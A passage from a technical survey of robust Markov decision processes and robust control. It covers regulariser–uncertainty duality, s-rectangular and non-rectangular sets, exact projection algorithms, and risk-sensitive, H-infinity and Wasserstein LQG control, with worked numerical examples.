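| Kullback-Leibler divergence from a reference policy μ, Σ π ln(π/μ) | ln(μ(a)/π(a\|s)) |
| Negative Tsallis entropy, (‖π_s‖₂² − 1)/2 | (1 − π(a\|s))/2 |

These intervals depend on the policy. Separate intervals fixed in advance always give a penalty that is linear in π_s, and none of the three penalties is linear, so the lower ends must change with the policy. This is an odd model of uncertainty, because the reward errors can change when the environment has not. If a policy plays two actions with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy bonus corresponds to reward errors of at least 0.11 for the first action and 2.30 for the second. Swapping the probabilities also swaps these errors.

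A set that couples the actions can avoid this dependence. Jiralerspong, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Compositional Generation via General Soft Operators and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, start from any convex penalty Ω on the simplex of action probabilities and define one fixed set from its convex conjugate:

R_s = { d : Ω*(−d) ≤ 0 }

To check that its support function at −π_s is Ω(π_s), let y = −d. Fenchel's inequality gives π_sᵀy ≤ Ω(π_s) + Ω*(y), so π_sᵀy ≤ Ω(π_s) whenever Ω*(y) ≤ 0. To attain this bound, take a subgradient y of Ω at π_s, for which Fenchel's inequality is an equality, and subtract Ω*(y) from all its entries. Since action probabilities sum to one, this lowers both the conjugate and the inner product with π_s by Ω*(y). The conjugate becomes 0, and the inner product becomes π_sᵀy − Ω*(y) = Ω(π_s). If Ω has no subgradient at π_s, as happens for the entropy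 when an action has probability zero, vectors in the set still come arbitrarily close to the bound.

An entropy regulariser Ω can agree with a support function on the set of policies, even though support functions are positively homogeneous and the entropy is not. Action probabilities sum to one, so no policy is a multiple of another, and homogeneity places no restriction on the values of Ω at different policies.

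For the negative entropy, the conjugate is ln Σ e^(y_a), and the set contains all d with Σ e^(−d_a) ≤ 1. With at least two actions, every term must be below 1, so every error d_a is positive. The set therefore never contains the nominal rewards, as Jiralerspong and colleagues point out, and an entropy bonus protects only against rewards that are higher than the nominal ones.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence from the uniform policy differs from the negative entropy only by the constant ln A, so both lead to the same choice in any single state. However, the divergence's uncertainty set contains all reward changes d with Σ e^(−d_a) ≤ A, including d = 0. With two actions, the reward of one may fall by nearly 0.69 if the other rises enough. If the first falls by 0.5, the second must rise by at least 1.05.

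The constant matters when episodes differ in length, because an entropy bonus adds up over the steps. Jiralerspong and colleagues generate proteins one amino acid at a time and score the finished sequence with a learned model. They mix the two kinds of penalty. On their largest task, a fluorescent protein of length 237, the average score of the distinct candidates was 2.44 with the entropy alone, 2.05 with the Kullback-Leibler penalty alone, and 2.95 with a mixture that gave the Kullback-Leibler penalty a weight of one quarter. These scores come from the learned model, so the experiment does not test whether the candidates remain good where that model is wrong.

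Earlier work had also connected regularisers with robustness. According to Derman and colleagues, Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021) established a duality between MDPs with general regularisers and MDPs with uncertain rewards. Brekelmans and colleagues (2022) derived the corresponding reward sets, and their worst-case rewards for the Kullback-Leibler and Tsallis penalties match the lower ends in the table. Both papers start from a linear program over how often a policy visits each state and action. Jiralerspong and colleagues caution that the equivalence holds at the optimum but may fail for other policies. Eysenbach and Levine (2022) studied the entropy regulariser and treated reward errors and transition errors separately. For transitions they proved only weak duality, which gives a bound, and only for specific uncertainty sets.

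### One transition budget per state

The transition probabilities can also be uncertain, with one budget β_s shared by all actions in state s. In an s-rectangular p-norm ball, the deviations d_a for the actions satisfy Σ_a ‖d_a‖_p^p ≤ β_s^p, and the entries of each d_a sum to zero.

The adversary's problem splits into two steps. If it allots a radius b(a) to action a, the most it can take from that action's expected next-state value is b(a)κ_q(v), by the formula for norm balls. The policy plays action a with probability π(a|s), so the total loss is γκ_q(v) Σ π(a|s)b(a). The radii must satisfy ‖b‖_p ≤ β_s, and Hölder's inequality gives the largest sum as β_s‖π_s‖_q. If the rewards also have a p-norm ball, of radius α_s, the whole penalty is

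(α_s + γβ_s κ_q(v)) · ‖π_s‖_q

Kumar and colleagues proved this formula for radii small enough that no probability becomes negative. Derman and colleagues' corresponding formula has ‖v‖_q instead of κ_q(v) because their ball lacks the sum constraint.

The norm determines how the adversary divides its budget. With the 2-norm, it gives each action a radius proportional to π(a|s). With the 1-norm, q = ∞ and the whole budget goes to the action the policy plays most often. With the ∞-norm, q = 1 and ‖π_s‖₁ = 1 for every policy. Every action then receives the full radius, and the set is (s,a)-rectangular.

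### When the best policy mixes actions

The robust update now has to choose a whole vector of action probabilities. Let Q(a) be the ordinary action value, r(s,a) + γp̂ᵀv, and let w be the penalty weight α_s + γβ_sκ_q(v). The update maximises

Σ π(a|s)Q(a) − w‖π_s‖_q

The solution is easiest to find from the adversary's side. Suppose the adversary can lower each action value Q(a) by an amount c(a) ≥ 0, subject to ‖c‖_p ≤ w, and wants the highest remaining value to be as low as possible. It should cut every value above some level x down to x and leave the others alone. The level follows from the budget:

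Σ (Q(a) − x)^p = w^p, summing over the actions with Q(a) > x

This x is also the value of the robust update. By Hölder's inequality, w‖π_s‖_q ≥ Σ π(a|s)c(a), so the score of any policy is at most Σ π(a|s)(Q(a) − c(a)). That is an average of numbers no larger than x. The policy with π(a|s) proportional to c(a)^(p−1) makes Hölder's inequality an equality and plays only actions that the adversary has cut to exactly x, so its score is x. The best policy is therefore

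π(a|s) proportional to (Q(a) − x)^(p−1) if Q(a) > x, and zero otherwise

Suppose two actions have values 5 and 4.8, the penalty weight is 1 and q = 2. The equation (5 − x)² + (4.8 − x)² = 1 gives x = 4.2. The differences from x are 0.8 and 0.6, and the policy plays the actions in proportion to them, with probabilities 0.57 and 0.43. Its ordinary expected value is 4.914 and its norm is 0.714, so its penalised value is 4.914 − 0.714 = 4.2. Always playing the first action gives a penalised value of 5 − 1 = 4.

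Mixing helps only if the gap between the two values, here 0.2, is less than w. Otherwise the adversary can't push the first action's value below the second's, and the best policy plays only the first. In general, an action receives positive probability only if its ordinary value exceeds x. A third action with value 4 would get probability zero in this example, while a softmax policy with temperature 1, the kind that an entropy bonus produces, would play it 17% of the time.

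With the 1-norm, the policy plays all actions above the threshold equally often, and x is the maximum over k of (sum of the k highest values − w)/k, which is 4.4 for the same two actions. With the ∞-norm, x = max Q(a) − w, and always playing the action with the highest value is optimal. For other norms, bisection between max Q(a) − w and max Q(a) finds x.

These searches take little time. In experiments on random MDPs with 50 states and 10 actions, Kumar and colleagues found that value iteration with the s-rectangular formulas took 1.2 times as long as ordinary value iteration for the 1-norm, 2.4 times for the 2-norm, and 41 times for the 10-norm, which needs bisection. Solving the 1-norm problem by linear programming took about 4.9 million times as long. They ran each experiment only a few times, so the small ratios are rough.

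### The twice-regularised update and its radius limit

Derman and colleagues call an MDP with the penalty (α_s + γβ_s‖v‖₂)‖π_s‖₂ twice regularised, because the penalty depends on both the policy and the value function. The update is no longer linear in v, and it converges only if the radius is small. If two value functions differ by at most δ in every state, their 2-norms can differ by as much as √S·δ, where S is the number of states. The ordinary part of the update multiplies a gap by γ, and the penalty can add γβ_s√S times the gap. The total factor is at most 1 − ε if

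β_s ≤ (1 − γ − ε)/(γ√S)

For γ = 0.99 and 100 states, the limit is about 0.001. A 2-norm radius of 0.001 lets the adversary move only about 0.0007 of probability from one state to another. Estimating a probability near one half with a standard error of 0.0007 takes about 500,000 trials of a single action, so in most applications the estimation error is far larger than the limit. For a general p-norm, S^(1/q) replaces √S. With the 1-norm, the limit does not depend on S and is about 0.01 in this example.

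The penalty can distort values substantially even below the limit. Suppose each of 100 states has a single action and gives a reward of 1 at every step. Each state then has a value of 100, whatever the transitions. With β_s = 0.001 and no uncertainty in the rewards, the twice-regularised value is about 50. If the reward is −1 instead, the true value is −100 and the twice-regularised value is −10,000. At radius 0.01, ten times the limit, repeated updates with the reward of −1 decrease the values without bound.

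The formula with κ_q(v) gives the correct value in both cases, since κ_q is zero when all states have equal values. It needs no separate limit on the radius if every vector in the ball is a distribution, but otherwise it may. In a zero-sum 1-norm ball, the absolute entries of a vector can add up to 1 + β, so the contraction is guaranteed only for β < (1 − γ)/γ. Exact sets inside the simplex need no limit, because the contraction proof in the first section works for every set of distributions.

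Derman and colleagues add a second bound on the radius, which makes the update monotone. It is the minimum of uᵀP̂_s z over non-negative vectors u and z of 2-norm 1, where P̂_s is the table of nominal transition probabilities from state s, with a row for each action. This minimum is the smallest entry of the table, though they write that its interpretation is unclear. The entries of u and of z each sum to at least 1, so the product is at least the smallest entry, and it equals that entry when u and z put all their weight on its row and column. No positive radius satisfies the second bound if some state is unreachable in one step, as on a grid where the agent moves one cell at a time. The first bound still guarantees convergence then, but the proof that the greedy policy is optimal uses monotonicity and no longer applies.

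### Speed and robustness in tests

On the 5×5 grid from the earlier section, the penalty formula of Derman and colleagues evaluated a policy more than 2,000 times faster than a numerical optimiser. The gap was wider for finding the best policy, which took 0.01 seconds with the ordinary update, 0.03 seconds with the regularised update that uses the formula, and 118.6 seconds with the optimiser, almost 4,000 times as long as the regularised update. Using four evaluation steps per improvement instead of one reduced the optimiser's time to 98.1 seconds, because the program needed 31 rounds instead of 67.

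They then tested a version of Q-learning, which updates the values of state-action pairs from observed transitions without a model. In the Mars Rover task, a rover looks for the shortest path across a 10×10 grid, and shorter routes carry a greater risk of hitting a rock. All three methods learned the task within about 100 iterations, which took less than 4 seconds for the ordinary and regularised methods and more than two minutes for the method with an optimiser. One update took 1.2 microseconds for the ordinary method, 7.7 for the regularised one and 30,000 for the one with an optimiser. When the rover later moved in random directions more often than in training, the two robust policies did about equally well, and both lost less than the ordinary policy. The radius was 0.01, which on 100 cells satisfies the convergence limit only for discount factors below about 0.91.

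A third set of tests used deep Q-networks, which store the values in a neural network. There are too many states to list, so the program estimates ‖v‖₂ from a random batch of past observations and smooths the estimate over time. It adds up the squares in the batch instead of averaging them, so a larger batch gives a larger penalty at the same radius. Derman and colleagues trained on three simulated control tasks with a radius of 0.0001, then changed physical properties such as gravity. One update took about 0.25 milliseconds for the ordinary network, 0.8 for the regularised one and 7.5 for one that used an optimiser. The regularised network did about as well as the one with the optimiser, and both were less sensitive to the changes than the ordinary network. The exception was the mass of the pole in the cart-pole task, where all three were similar. In the mountain car task, in which an underpowered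 car must build up speed to climb a hill, the regularised network performed much better than the other two when gravity changed.

These gains probably come from the penalty's effect on training, for instance through lower target values, because the penalty doesn't change how the policies rank in these three tasks. Every step earns the same reward until the episode ends, so a policy's discounted return depends only on how long its episodes last. All states and actions had the same radius, so once the values settle, the penalty is also the same at every step. Subtracting a small constant from a constant reward changes the size of the returns but not the ranking of the policies. In the Mars Rover task the rewards vary, and the penalty acts as an extra negative reward at each step.

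The factor of several thousand in the speed comparison comes largely from using a general-purpose optimiser as the baseline, and a good exact algorithm avoids most of it. For the ball without simplex constraints, the closed form gives the same minimum that the optimiser computes. For exact 1-norm sets, the sorting method solves each inner problem in one pass, and Iyengar's similar procedure took less than twice as long as the ordinary method on 500 states.

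### Exact updates by projection

Ho and colleagues developed such algorithms for s-rectangular sets that keep all the simplex constraints. Their sets limit a sum of distances over actions, Σ_a D_a(p_a, p̂_a) ≤ β_s, where D_a can be a weighted 1-norm, the square of a weighted 2-norm, or a divergence. The update no longer has a simple penalty formula, but it keeps the structure of the threshold rule.

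By the minimax theorem, the update has the same value if the adversary chooses its models first and the decision maker then picks the best action. The robust value is therefore the lowest level x to which the adversary can push the expected values of all actions within its budget. A program can find it in three steps:

1. Guess a level x.
2. For each action, find the distribution closest to p̂_a whose expected value is at most x. This is a projection, and its distance is the least budget the adversary needs for that action.
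3. Add up the distances. If the sum exceeds β_s, raise x. Otherwise lower it, and repeat until x is accurate enough.

In the three-state example with v = (10, 6, 2) and no rewards or discounting, suppose one action has the nominal model (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), with expected value 7.2, and a second has (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), with expected value 6.8. The two actions share a 1-norm budget of 0.2. The adversary can lower both values to 6.6 by moving 0.075 of probability from the best state to the worst for the first action and 0.025 for the second. These changes have 1-norm distances of 0.15 and 0.05, which use up the budget, so the robust value is 6.6. If the agent always took the same action, the adversary could use the whole budget against it, and the value would be at most 6.4.

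In this example the closed form gives the same answer, because no probability reaches zero. It fails on the two actions from the dispute over the simplex constraints, A with (0.5, 0, 0.5) and B with (0, 0.95, 0.05). The adversary lowers A by 8 per unit of probability moved and B by only 4, so the best policy plays B twice as often as A, and the exact worst case is 5.6. The threshold rule treats both actions as equally easy to attack, so it plays each half the time and predicts a worst case of 5.5. The rule that all actions above the threshold should get equal probability under the 1-norm therefore holds only while no non-negativity constraint binds.

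The table gives the number of arithmetic steps for S states and A actions, leaving out factors that depend only on the required accuracy. An ordinary sweep takes on the order of AS² steps.

| Uncertainty set | One projection | One robust sweep |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted 1-norm | S log S | AS² log S |
| Weighted 2-norm | S² | AS³ |
| Kullback-Leibler | S log A | AS² log A |
| Reversed Kullback-Leibler | S log A | AS² log A |

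The best earlier method for the weighted 1-norm needed AS³ log S steps per sweep, and general-purpose interior-point solvers need about A³S³ in practice. The Kullback-Leibler projection is fast because its dual has one variable, as in the section on divergence balls.

Ho and colleagues compared their programs with three commercial solvers, CPLEX, Gurobi and MOSEK. Single projections for the 1-norm ran 240 to 1,500 times faster. Whole updates ran only 10 to 430 times faster, because the solvers could use an efficient reformulation of the full problem. For the 2-norm, the advantage ranged from 4 to 260 times. Complete value iteration on a random problem with 100 states and 100 actions took 104 seconds for the 1-norm, compared with 16,941 seconds for the fastest commercial solver. For the 2-norm, the times were 590 and 10,014 seconds. Only MOSEK could handle the logarithms in the two divergences,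 and it had numerical trouble on most of the larger problems.

The older homotopy method, which works only for the 1-norm and traces how the solution changes as the budget grows, is a stronger competitor. On the random problems, it was faster than the new method with 10 states and slightly slower with 20, and on the largest problem it took 4,241 seconds, about forty times as long. It was faster on all fifteen standard benchmark problems, taking 31 seconds on the taxi benchmark, compared with 560 for the new method. This difference may arise because many of the benchmarks have few possible next states per action, whereas each action in the random problems could reach 30% of the states. The older algorithm is still the better choice for sparse 1-norm problems.

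### Budgets that span states

Errors in different states are often related, for instance because they depend on the same unknown physical constant. An uncertainty set that reflects this is not rectangular, so finding the worst case can be NP-hard. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem proved the hardness result in 2013 by a reduction from integer programming.

When two states share an unknown probability, computing the worst-case reward can require solving a 0–1 integer problem. Let x be an unknown number between 0 and 1. From the first state, the process moves to the second with probability x and otherwise ends with no reward. From the second, it earns a reward of 1 with probability 1 − x and otherwise ends with no reward. Without discounting, the expected reward is x(1 − x), which is zero only if x is 0 or 1. Now take n such pairs of states with unknowns x₁, …, xₙ, start in each pair with equal probability,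 and let the uncertainty set impose linear constraints on the unknowns. The worst-case reward is zero exactly when the constraints have a solution in zeros and ones, and deciding whether they do is NP-complete. Under rectangularity, the adversary could set the probabilities in the two states of a pair independently, and this difficulty would disappear.

Some coupled sets remain easy to handle. Goyal and Grand-Clément (2023) assume that every transition distribution is a combination of a few unknown factors. In the simplest version, p(·|s,a) = Σᵢ uᵢ(s,a)wᵢ, where the weights uᵢ(s,a) are known, non-negative and sum to one, and each factor wᵢ is a distribution with its own uncertainty set. The worst case of pᵀv is then Σᵢ uᵢ(s,a) · min wᵢᵀv. The same wᵢ attains the minimum for every state-action pair, so a sweep needs only one inner minimisation per factor. Suppose the first factor lies in the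 example's total variation ball of radius 0.1 around p̂, with a worst-case value of 6.4, and the second always leads to the state worth 6. The same two minimisations then give a worst-case value of 6.2 for an action with equal weights and 6.36 for one with weights 0.9 and 0.1.

This relies on the rewards not depending on the next state. If they did, the adversary would minimise wᵢᵀ(r(s,a,·) + γv), and the worst factor could differ between state-action pairs. This is consistent with the 2024 result from the first section that only rectangular sets permit dynamic programming without restrictions on the rewards.

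Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular L_p Robust Markov Decision Processes*, study a single p-norm budget β shared by all the model's transition probabilities. They observe that the resulting ball is a union of (s,a)-rectangular sets. If b(s,a) is the distance between a model in the ball and the nominal model at each state-action pair, then ‖b‖_p ≤ β. The adversary can therefore first divide the budget among the state-action pairs and then solve a rectangular problem with radii b(s,a).

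For a rectangular norm ball, the worst-case deviation is b(s,a) times a vector that is the same for every state-action pair, because it depends only on the value function. The worst-case transition matrix is the nominal one minus a matrix of rank one, and the Sherman-Morrison formula gives the inverse of such a change explicitly. Let J be the nominal return of the policy, v its nominal value function and D(s) the discounted expected number of visits to state s. Let b_π(s) be the average radius under the policy, and let v_b be the value function that the policy would have if b_π were the reward. The robust return is

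J − γ · max over b and k of [ (kᵀv)(Dᵀb_π) / (1 + γkᵀv_b) ]

where k runs over the vectors that sum to zero and have p-norm at most 1. The factor kᵀv measures how much each unit of radius lowers the next state's value, and Dᵀb_π is larger when the adversary spends its budget in states that the policy visits often. The denominator corrects for the way the attack changes which states the policy visits.

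For small β the denominator is close to 1, and the penalty is approximately γβκ_q(v)‖D_π‖_q, where D_π lists the discounted visits to every state-action pair. A budget shared across the whole model therefore multiplies the penalty by the norm of the visit counts, just as a budget shared between actions in the s-rectangular case multiplies it by the norm of the action probabilities. For reward errors with a shared norm budget β, the penalty β‖D_π‖_q is exact, and Gadot and colleagues (2024) used it to regularise visit frequencies.

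Suppose two states have rewards 1 and 0, and a single action leads to each state with probability 0.5. With γ = 0.9 and starting from the state with reward 1, the nominal return is 5.5. If each state has its own 2-norm ball of radius 0.1, the worst-case return is 4.86. If the two states share a single budget of 0.1, the worst-case return is about 5.05, and the approximation gives the same number.

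Kumar and colleagues argue in the same 2025 paper that rectangular sets are far too large, because a ball occupies an exponentially small part of the smallest box around it, about 0.25% in ten dimensions. But the worst case depends on the support function, not the volume, and in n dimensions the box's support function is at most √n times the ball's. The box therefore does make the worst case too pessimistic, but by much less than the volumes suggest.

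No contractive Bellman update is known for the shared budget, so value iteration is not available. The maximisation over b and k is also not convex, because it contains products of the two. The problem's complexity remains open. Kumar and colleagues point out that the known hardness proof needs uncertainty sets with many linear constraints, which a single norm ball does not have, and they call the problem "potentially tractable". Policy gradient methods can find a policy within ε of the robust optimum in O(1/ε⁴) steps, if another procedure supplies the worst-case model at each step.

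## Use in robust control

Engineers who steer aircraft, robots or power grids meet the same worst-case problem with continuous states. They minimise a cost, and the part of the model they trust least is usually the random noise that disturbs the system. In the standard linear model, the state x and the control u determine the next state through

x′ = Ax + Bu + w

where the matrices A and B are known and w is the noise. Each step costs xᵀQx + uᵀRu, so both large deviations from zero and large controls are expensive. If the noise has mean zero and the controller observes the state, the best policy is linear, u = −Kx. A backward recursion called the Riccati equation gives K, and the noise distribution does not enter it. If the sensors are noisy too, the controller applies the same K to an estimate of the state, which a Kalman filter computes when all noise is Gaussian. Engineers call this linear-quadratic-Gaussian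 (LQG) control.

The adversary now picks the noise distribution and maximises a cost, so the formulas need neither minus sign from the earlier sections.

### Relative-entropy constraints

Petersen, James and Dupuis (2000), in *Minimax optimal control of stochastic uncertain systems with relative entropy constraints*, limited the adversary by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which control theorists call relative entropy. Their budget applies to the joint distribution of all the noise over the whole horizon. Let J be the total cost and ρ the budget. With the signs changed for costs, the dual from the section on divergence balls is

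max E_p[J] = min over θ > 0 of [ θ log E[e^(J/θ)] + θρ ]

where the expectation on the right uses the nominal noise. For each θ, this leaves a control problem whose objective is the expected exponential of the cost.

Control theorists had already solved that problem, Jacobson in 1973 for a controller that observes the state and Whittle in 1981 for one with noisy sensors. They were studying risk-sensitive control, in which the exponential gives rare, large losses more weight than an average does. This is equivalent to penalizing the adversary by θ for each unit of divergence, as shown in the section on divergence balls.

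In most applications, the error in the model depends on what the system is doing. Petersen (2006), in *Minimax LQG Control*, therefore lets the budget grow with a signal z, a known linear function of the state and the control:

D(p, p̂) ≤ E_p[ d + ½ Σ ‖z‖² ]

Suppose the engineer's model omits a feedback effect, so that the true disturbance is w + Δz for some unknown matrix Δ of norm at most 1. Shifting the mean of a standard Gaussian vector by m produces a divergence of ½‖m‖², so the omitted effect adds at most ½‖z‖² per step, which is within the budget. The same argument applies to time-varying gains and bounded nonlinearities. In the dual, ½Σ‖z‖² + d is added to J/θ in the exponent.

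The set also contains distributions that the engineer may not have had in mind. In Petersen's example, a standard normal variable η has cost ½η², and the budget is ½. The worst-case expected cost is 1.573, which the adversary reaches by keeping the mean at 0 and raising the variance from 1 to about 3.15. If the only real uncertainty were a shift of the mean by at most 1, the worst-case expected cost would be 1.

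With noisy sensors, the solution needs two Riccati recursions, one backward in time for the control and one forward for the filter. Unlike a Kalman filter, this filter depends on the cost matrix Q, and its estimates are biased towards states with high cost. Petersen tested the controller on a simulated two-state system over 500 steps, with an unknown gain between −1 and 1. The LQG controller performed slightly better when the gain was zero, as it must, but much worse over the whole range.

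### One step by hand

Suppose the state is 2, the dynamics are x′ = x + u + w with standard normal w, and the cost is u² + x′². The ordinary solution is u = −1. The next state then has mean 1 and variance 1, and its expected squared value is 2. With a penalty of θ = 4 per unit of divergence, the worst case is

4 log E[e^(x′²/4)] = 2 + 2 log 2 ≈ 3.39

More generally, for a mean m and any θ above 2, the Gaussian integral gives

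θ log E[e^(x′²/θ)] = s·m² + (θ/2) log s, where s = θ/(θ − 2)

The worst-case model is again normal, with mean sm and variance s. At θ = 4 the mean and variance are both 2, so the expected squared state is 6. The divergence from the nominal model is 0.653, which gives a penalty of 4 × 0.653 = 2.61 and a penalized value of 6 − 2.61 = 3.39.

| θ | Worst-case mean and variance | Expected squared state | After the penalty |
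|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.25 | 2.81 | 2.37 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 3.39 |
| 3 | 3 | 12 | 4.65 |
| 2.5 | 5 | 30 | 7.01 |
| 2.1 | 21 | 462 | 24.2 |

The value becomes infinite at θ = 2. The normal density decays like e^(−x²/2), and for θ ≤ 2 the factor e^(x²/θ) grows at least as fast as the density decays. The adversary then gains more from each further deviation than it loses to the penalty. Control theorists call this θ the breakdown point.

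Only the term s·m² depends on the control. Minimising u² + s(2 + u)² gives u = −2s/(1 + s), or −4/3 at θ = 4. This robust control is larger in magnitude than the ordinary one. It raises the expected cost under the nominal model from 3 to 3.22, but lowers the penalised worst case from 4.39 to 4.05.

### The link to H-infinity control

H-infinity control uses no probabilities. The adversary chooses the disturbance w directly, with no limit on its size, and the controller must keep the total cost below g² times the disturbance energy Σ‖w‖² when the system starts from rest. Here g is the attenuation level, and a smaller g means better protection. Başar and Bernhard's textbook on the subject treats this as a game in which the adversary maximizes the total cost minus g² times the disturbance energy.

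In the scalar step the adversary maximises (m + w)² − g²w². The maximum is m²g²/(g² − 1) if g > 1, and infinite otherwise. With g² = θ/2 this equals s·m², the part of the risk-sensitive cost that depends on the control. The two match because shifting the mean by w produces a divergence of w²/2, and so a penalty of θw²/2. The remaining term of the risk-sensitive cost, 2 log 2 in the example, comes from the larger variance, and no control can change it. When the controller observes the state and the noise has identity covariance, the risk-sensitive controller with penalty θ is therefore the H-infinity controller for g = √(θ/2). The breakdown point corresponds to the best attenuation level any controller can reach.

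The breakdown point rises with the horizon. If the system repeats the scalar step with cost x² + u² each time, the Riccati recursion gives a breakdown point of 2 for one step and 3.41 for two, and it approaches 4 for long horizons. With θ = 3, the worst case is therefore finite for one step but infinite for two or more. Over a long horizon, as θ falls towards 4, the policy goes from the ordinary solution, u = −0.62x, to u = −x. Under u = −x, the next state equals the latest disturbance and the next control cancels it, so each unit of disturbance energy adds two units of cost, which gives g² = 2, or θ = 4.

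Outside the linear-quadratic setting, the exact match with a deterministic game requires the problem to have some other structure. *Risk-Sensitive Stochastic Optimal Control on Positive Cones* (2026) establishes such a match for risk-averse problems whose dynamics and costs are affine in the disturbances.

### A fixed penalty or a fixed budget

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent used these methods to model decision makers who distrust their model of the economy. They call the version with fixed θ the multiplier problem and the version with fixed ρ the constraint problem. *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2006) relates several such games to one another, to risk-sensitive criteria and to the max-min theory of choice under ambiguity.

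The constraint and multiplier problems share an optimal policy when a single divergence budget ρ covers the whole future. By duality, the constraint problem minimises θ log E[e^(J/θ)] + θρ over both θ and the policy, where J is the cost. With θ fixed at its best value, the term θρ is constant, so the best policy also solves the multiplier problem for that θ. The converse holds if the multiplier game has a saddle point, meaning a policy and a noise distribution that are best replies to each other. The policy then solves the constraint problem whose budget is the divergence of that distribution from the reference model.

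The budget that matches a given θ depends on the starting state. In the scalar step, the multiplier policy for θ = 4 corresponds to a budget of 0.376 from state 2, but 0.153 from state 0 and 5.71 from state 10. A fixed θ gives the adversary a larger budget when the system is far from its target. If the engineer instead allows the same budget of 0.376 in every state, as a rectangular robust Bellman update would, the best θ at state 10 is about 12.7 and the control is −5.43, compared with −6.67 under the multiplier policy. The control at state 2 is still −4/3, so the fixed-budget policy is no longer linear in the state.

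A practical reason to prefer the multiplier problem is that the divergences of successive steps add up, so a fixed penalty per unit of divergence splits into one penalty per step and the value function stays quadratic. The constraint problem has the advantage that, in the scalar step, its worst case is finite for every finite divergence budget, because the best θ is always above 2.

### Total variation balls

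In *Dynamic Programming Subject to Total Variation Distance Ambiguity* (2014), Tzortzis, Charalambous and Charalambous place a total variation ball around each transition distribution of a controlled process. Their recursion adds the penalty βκ_∞ from the section on norm balls to the ordinary expected cost. They show that the discounted recursion is a contraction and give a policy iteration algorithm.

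Long-run average costs need more care because the adversary can make some states unreachable. In the three-state example, a total variation radius of 0.6 gave the worst-case model (0, 0.2, 0.8), which assigns probability zero to the best state. If the worst-case models in all states do the same, the system never returns to the best state, and the average cost may depend on the starting state. *Infinite Horizon Average Cost Dynamic Programming Subject to Total Variation Distance Ambiguity* (2015) gives a single dynamic programming equation for the case where every state can be reached from every other under the worst-case model of each stationary policy. It also gives a pair of equations that does not need this condition.

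Total variation balls do not suit quadratic costs on an unbounded space because the worst-case expected cost is infinite at every positive radius, as it is for the heavy-tailed losses in the section on divergence balls.

### Wasserstein penalties and balls

The order-2 Wasserstein distance suits quadratic costs because it penalizes the square of the distance moved. In *Distributional Robustness in Minimax Linear Quadratic Control with Wasserstein Distance*, Kim and Yang (2021) estimate the noise distribution from samples and penalize the adversary by λ times the squared Wasserstein distance from that estimate. By Wasserstein duality, the adversary moves each sample separately. If the value function is quadratic, each move has an explicit formula and the updated value function is also quadratic. The optimal policy is linear in the state, plus an offset when the samples have a nonzero mean.

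In the scalar step, the adversary moves a sample that would lead to x′ to λx′/(λ − 1), and the worst case is λ/(λ − 1) times the nominal expectation. At λ = 2 the factor is 2 and the worst case is 4. The factor equals s at θ = 4, so the control is again −4/3. The Riccati equations of Petersen and of Kim and Yang also agree over longer horizons, where a Wasserstein penalty λ and a relative-entropy penalty θ = 2λ give the same K if the noise covariance is the identity. Kim and Yang's method also breaks down unless λ exceeds the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that describes how the noise affects the next value function.

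A ball of radius ρ around the nominal noise distribution is harder to handle if the adversary can choose a new distribution in every state. In the scalar step, the worst case is (√(m² + 1) + ρ)². The term 2ρ√(m² + 1) in its expansion means that the value function is no longer quadratic after one step. Kim and Yang note that dynamic programming for this problem does not scale. They use the penalised policy instead. By weak duality, its worst-case cost is at most λρ² plus the penalised value, and they choose λ to make this bound small. For the same reason, *Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity* treats the Riccati solution as a conservative reference for its learned policies, not as an exact benchmark.

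### When linear policies are optimal

The ball problem becomes tractable again if the adversary must fix the noise distributions before the system starts. In *Distributionally Robust Linear Quadratic Control*, Taşkesen, Iancu and colleagues (2023) give each noise term, including the sensor noise, its own Wasserstein ball around a Gaussian distribution. They prove that a policy linear in the observations is optimal among all policies, even though the balls contain many non-Gaussian distributions.

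Taşkesen, Iancu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimality of Linear Policies in Distributionally Robust Linear Quadratic Control*, extend the result to relative entropy and several other divergences, and let the adversary use nonzero means. Their proof squeezes the value of the game between two bounds:

- For an upper bound, the controller may use only affine policies, and the adversary may use any distribution whose mean and covariance are allowed.
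- For a lower bound, the adversary moves first and may use only Gaussian distributions. An affine policy is then the controller's best reply, by standard LQG theory.

Both restricted games depend only on means and covariances and differ only in who moves first. Their values are equal by a minimax theorem, so the original game has the same value. The worst-case noise is Gaussian with mean zero, because the controller could cancel any predictable bias. Its variance in every direction is at least the nominal variance.

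In this setting, the adversary changes the optimal policy only because the state is measured imperfectly. With mean-zero noise and an observed state, K does not depend on the noise distribution, so the ordinary policy is already robust, as Taşkesen and colleagues point out. Kim and Yang's adversary does change K with an observed state, because it can shift the mean of the noise in response to the state. If a state with variance 1 is measured with an error of variance 1, the best estimate is half the measurement. If the state's distribution may lie within Wasserstein distance 0.1 of the nominal one, the adversary raises its standard deviation to 1.1, and the best estimate becomes about 0.55 times the measurement.

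Taşkesen and colleagues draw from the 2025 result the rule of thumb that an engineer who doubts the noise model should inflate its covariance. This helps only if the inflation is uneven, because multiplying all noise covariances by the same factor never changes an LQG policy. For example, if the measurement error also has radius 0.1, both variances rise to 1.21 and the best estimate is again half the measurement.

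The Frank-Wolfe algorithm computes the worst-case covariances by solving an ordinary LQG problem in each round. It was faster than the commercial solver MOSEK at every horizon tested. In tests on ten random two-dimensional problems, the robust policy had far lower worst-case costs at large radii and lost little performance when the nominal model was correct. However, these systems were easy to control because the entries of A were at most 0.1, so a disturbance almost vanished after one step.

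### Noise that is correlated over time

Putting a separate ball around each noise term misses a common modeling error, because noise is often correlated over time. Nylöf, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimality of Affine Policies in Distributionally Robust Linear-Quadratic Control*, put a single Wasserstein ball around the whole noise sequence, so the adversary can introduce any correlation. The separation of estimation from control, on which LQG theory rests, then fails, but they still prove that an affine policy is optimal and that the worst-case model is an affine transformation of the nominal noise. They compute both by updating the controller and the adversary in turn, each in response to the other. The gradients come from Danskin's theorem (the slope argument in the section on support functions), which was about twice as fast as automatic differentiation.

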